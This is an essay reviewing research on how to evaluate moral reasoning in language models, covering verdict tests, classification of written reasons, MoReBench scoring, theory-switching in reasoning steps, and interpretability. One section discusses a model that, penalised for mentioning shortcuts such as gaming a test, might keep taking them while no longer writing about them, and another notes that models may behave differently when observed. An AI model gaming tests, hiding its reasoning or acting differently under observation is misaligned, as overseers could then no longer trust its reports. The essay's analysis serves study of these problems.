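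Their most useful proposal for separating moral theories is to vary morally relevant and irrelevant features within one scenario. A competent model should respond to whether a lie to one's spouse is part of a surprise party and ignore whether it is told on a Monday or a Tuesday. In the heater case, the day of the week should make no difference under any theory, while the number of likely injuries should matter to a consequentialist but not to someone applying an exceptionless rule.

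These tests can rule out crude imitation, such as a tendency to refuse whenever "safety test" appears, but not a sufficiently good imitation, because a model could learn which features usually change people's verdicts without using them as reasons. People also sometimes disagree about which features are relevant. The authors acknowledge that moral norms vary between cultures and say that no clever test can solve this. May doesn't think current systems have moral competence, though he thinks future ones might.

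### The reasons that models write down

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar warn in *Beyond Verdicts* that existing evaluations may not adequately assess moral reasoning. An alternative to scoring verdicts is to read the reasons a model gives. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) did this with 640 dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes have failed and the model must choose which of two people or groups to save. Another language model then sorted the reasons into 16 types, eight labelled consequentialist and eight deontological. The sorting was fairly accurate on a sample that the researchers had labelled by hand (an F1 score of 0.82, where 1 is perfect).

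Models' reasons were more often deontological when they reasoned before deciding, and more often consequentialist when they decided first and explained afterwards. Which theory the models appear to follow therefore depends on whether the prompt asks for reasons before or after the verdict.

Reasons written before a verdict also provide a different kind of evidence from reasons written after it. An explanation written afterward can't have influenced the verdict. The model may have processed the same considerations earlier, but it may also be producing a justification to fit the verdict it has already reached. Reasons written first become part of the model's input when it decides, so they can affect the verdict.

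The labels are also open to question. Samway and colleagues classify saving someone for their past contributions as consequentialist, but saving the person does not bring about those contributions. Rewarding past contributions looks more like giving someone what they deserve. They classify saving the vulnerable as deontological, though a utilitarian might favour it if vulnerable people had more to gain.

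In every model, reasons were more deontological when the groups were equal in size and more consequentialist when one was larger. The task itself partly explains this difference. "Save the larger number" is a natural reason for choosing five people over one, but it can't favour either side when each has one person. The same decision procedure could therefore produce different reasons in the two kinds of case.

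Mahajan's *Mapping Moral Reasoning in LLMs* relied more directly on wording. It scored 90 model answers on eleven ethical perspectives by counting moral vocabulary and measuring how closely each sentence resembled standard statements of each theory. This method can identify an answer that sounds Kantian, but it would be less reliable for an answer like Kant's own essay on lying, parts of which sound consequentialist.

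### Scoring the quality of reasoning

*MoReBench* (2025) assesses how well models reason without requiring a particular verdict. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 scoring criteria for 1,000 scenarios. A response might earn credit for identifying an affected person or for explaining why one consideration outweighs another. To check that the scoring did not favour one side, other experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 cases. The two sides received almost the same average scores, 0.53 and 0.55.

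Across 14 models, the reasoning written before the final answer met 81.1% of the criteria for avoiding harmful advice but only 47.9% of those for integrating competing considerations. (These averages are from the paper's results table; the figures in its text are 77.5% and 41.5%.) Avoiding harmful advice is therefore poor evidence that a model has weighed the considerations on each side.

In a separate set of 150 scenarios, models had to reason within a named theory. They scored 65.9% on average for Kantian deontology, 64.8% for act utilitarianism and 58.0% for virtue ethics. The paper describes this as partiality towards the first two. But the models had been told which theory to use, as in Xu and Sun's positive control, so the scores measure how well they can argue in each style, not which theory they would choose.

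A high score also does not establish that the written reasoning produced the answer. Models that scored higher on their reasoning tended to score higher on their final answers when the researchers corrected for length (r = 0.47, p = 0.08). Without the correction, the correlation was 0.21 and far from significant. These correlations compare different models, and a capable model could do well on both reasoning and answers even if its reasoning had no effect on its answers.

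In several model families, smaller models scored higher than larger ones before the length correction. *MoReBench* suggests that larger models may do more of their reasoning implicitly, while smaller ones have to write it out. If so, a short explanation might omit considerations the model used. For some commercial models, the researchers could see only summaries of the reasoning, which might omit still more.

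### Reasoning that changes theory

In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) examined whether models keep to one theory from step to step. They told three models to identify the moral issue, consider intentions and context, evaluate the case from several perspectives, and then reach a judgment. For each step, a scoring model divided 100 points among five theories, and the theory with the most points counted as dominant.

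The dominant theory changed between consecutive steps 55.4% to 57.7% of the time, and only 16.4% to 17.8% of responses kept the same dominant theory throughout. This makes it hard to describe a whole response as Kantian or utilitarian, but it doesn't show that the models repeatedly changed how they were deciding.

The leading theory typically received only about 35 of the 100 points. If deontology led utilitarianism by 35 to 30 at one step and trailed it by 30 to 35 at the next, that would count as a complete switch. The prompt may also have caused some of the changes. All three models moved towards utilitarianism at the third step, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that asking for several perspectives may invite a comparison of costs and benefits. Someone applying a single theory might also consider intentions at one step and consequences at the next.

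It is unclear whether the switches are flaws. The scoring model rated how well each response justified its switches, and the averages were only about 0.19. Responses with no switches automatically received 1 and account for nearly all of those averages, so the scoring model must have given almost no credit to the switches themselves. Human annotators disagreed with it, endorsing the switches as logically justified in 94.4% of 90 judgments. They also rated stable and unstable responses as equally coherent.

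Switching theories may still be related to how easily a model changes its verdict. Huang and colleagues presented three persuasive challenges to each of 40 responses. The model changed its judgment in 88.3% of challenges to responses that had switched theories and 68.3% of challenges to stable ones. The difference was largest for challenges that emphasised consequences (80% against 40%). The reported p-value of 0.015 overstates the evidence because it was calculated as if all 120 challenges were independent, when each response faced three. This finding is more useful than the switching rate because it links what a model wrote to what it later did.

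Huang and colleagues also trained probes to predict the theory scores from activations at the end of each step. The probes did better than a baseline that used only the step number. But the model had just written the text that the scoring model labelled, so the activations would likely contain information about that text whether or not the theory affected the verdict.

### Whether written reasoning reflects the computation

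Written reasoning is faithful to the extent that it reports what led to the answer. Huang and colleagues cite earlier research which found that it is often a justification after the fact. A sentence such as "I must not lie" may therefore be only weak evidence that a rule against lying caused a refusal. If a model writes it in 90% of refusals caused by that rule (the hit rate) and in 60% of refusals with some other cause (the false-alarm rate), its Bayes factor is 1.5, so seeing the sentence multiplies the odds that the rule was the cause by only 1.5.

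Training could change these rates. If a developer penalises a model whenever its written reasoning discusses a shortcut, such as gaming a test instead of solving the problem, the model might take fewer shortcuts, or it might just stop writing about them.

In the second case, reasoning that mentions no shortcut would become weaker evidence that the model took none. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model fails to mention 10% of its shortcuts before the penalty and 40% afterwards, and that it never mentions a shortcut it didn't take. If an observer initially thinks there is a 50% chance of a shortcut, reasoning that mentions none lowers that chance to 9% (0.1/1.1) before the penalty, but only to 29% (0.4/1.4) afterwards. Similarly, a developer who penalised a model for writing about costs and benefits might end up with reasoning that mentions only duties, while outcomes still affected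 the verdicts.

The researcher can test written reasoning by changing it. Before refusing to write the heater letter, the model might write, "Nobody ran the test, so this would be a lie." She could replace that sentence with one about the risk of a fire, let the model continue, and compare the results over many requests. If the refusals changed as they would under a rule against lying, for instance by disappearing when the letter was risky but truthful, that would be evidence that the written reason mattered. If nothing changed, the model might have ignored the sentence, or it might have worked out again from the original request that the letter was false.

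### Does interpretability have to start from behaviour?

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that researchers can't identify a model's mental states by examining its internals alone. They use the example of believing a claim versus accepting it. Accepting a claim means treating it as a sufficient basis for action without necessarily believing it, as a lawyer might accept a client's innocence for the purposes of a trial. Belief should respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, whereas acceptance can change with the practical stakes. A probe that detects which statements a model treats as true could be detecting either. To tell them apart, researchers have to vary the evidence and the stakes and observe what the model does.

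The same argument applies to duties. A direction that is active when a model refuses to lie might represent a rule against lying, or a policy that the model follows only while the stakes are low. Friedman and Duede recommend varying the model's instructions, the prompt, the tools it can use and the earlier conversation. The heater refusal would be better evidence of a rule if the model also refused to send the false letter when it controlled an email account and had many other tasks to finish.

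They compare this with research on electric fish, which adjust their electric fields to avoid interfering with one another. Researchers had studied the fish using signals that covered the whole body, until they observed how the fish hunted and realised that prey produce much narrower signals. Testing with those led them to a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed. Similarly, someone who studies moral reasoning only through trolley problems may never activate the parts of a model that matter when it has a promise to keep.

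The main reply is that different computations can produce the same verdicts, so behaviour alone doesn't establish the process behind it. Suppose one model never lies, and another gives lying a penalty of 20 and lies only if the benefit is greater. If no benefit in the tests exceeds 10, the two models will give identical verdicts. Raising the benefit to 30 would reveal the difference, but not if the second model's penalty were 200. Looking inside the models could help, because only the second needs a quantity that tracks the benefit and feeds into the decision. Goldstein and Levinstein, whose approach Friedman and Duede criticise, emphasise that "we have perfect internal access to LLMs", whereas the behavioural evidence is more limited than it is for people.

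Friedman and Duede accept that internal methods are worth pursuing and that behaviour can mislead. They note that models' reports about themselves are often wrong and that a model may behave differently when it detects an observer. Their argument is strongest as a claim about how to choose hypotheses. Researchers would not know which internal quantity to look for without the idea that a large enough benefit would outweigh a very strong reason against an act but not an exceptionless rule. The argument gives less support to the claim that behaviour should supply most of the evidence, because the two models in the example can agree on every case anyone tries.
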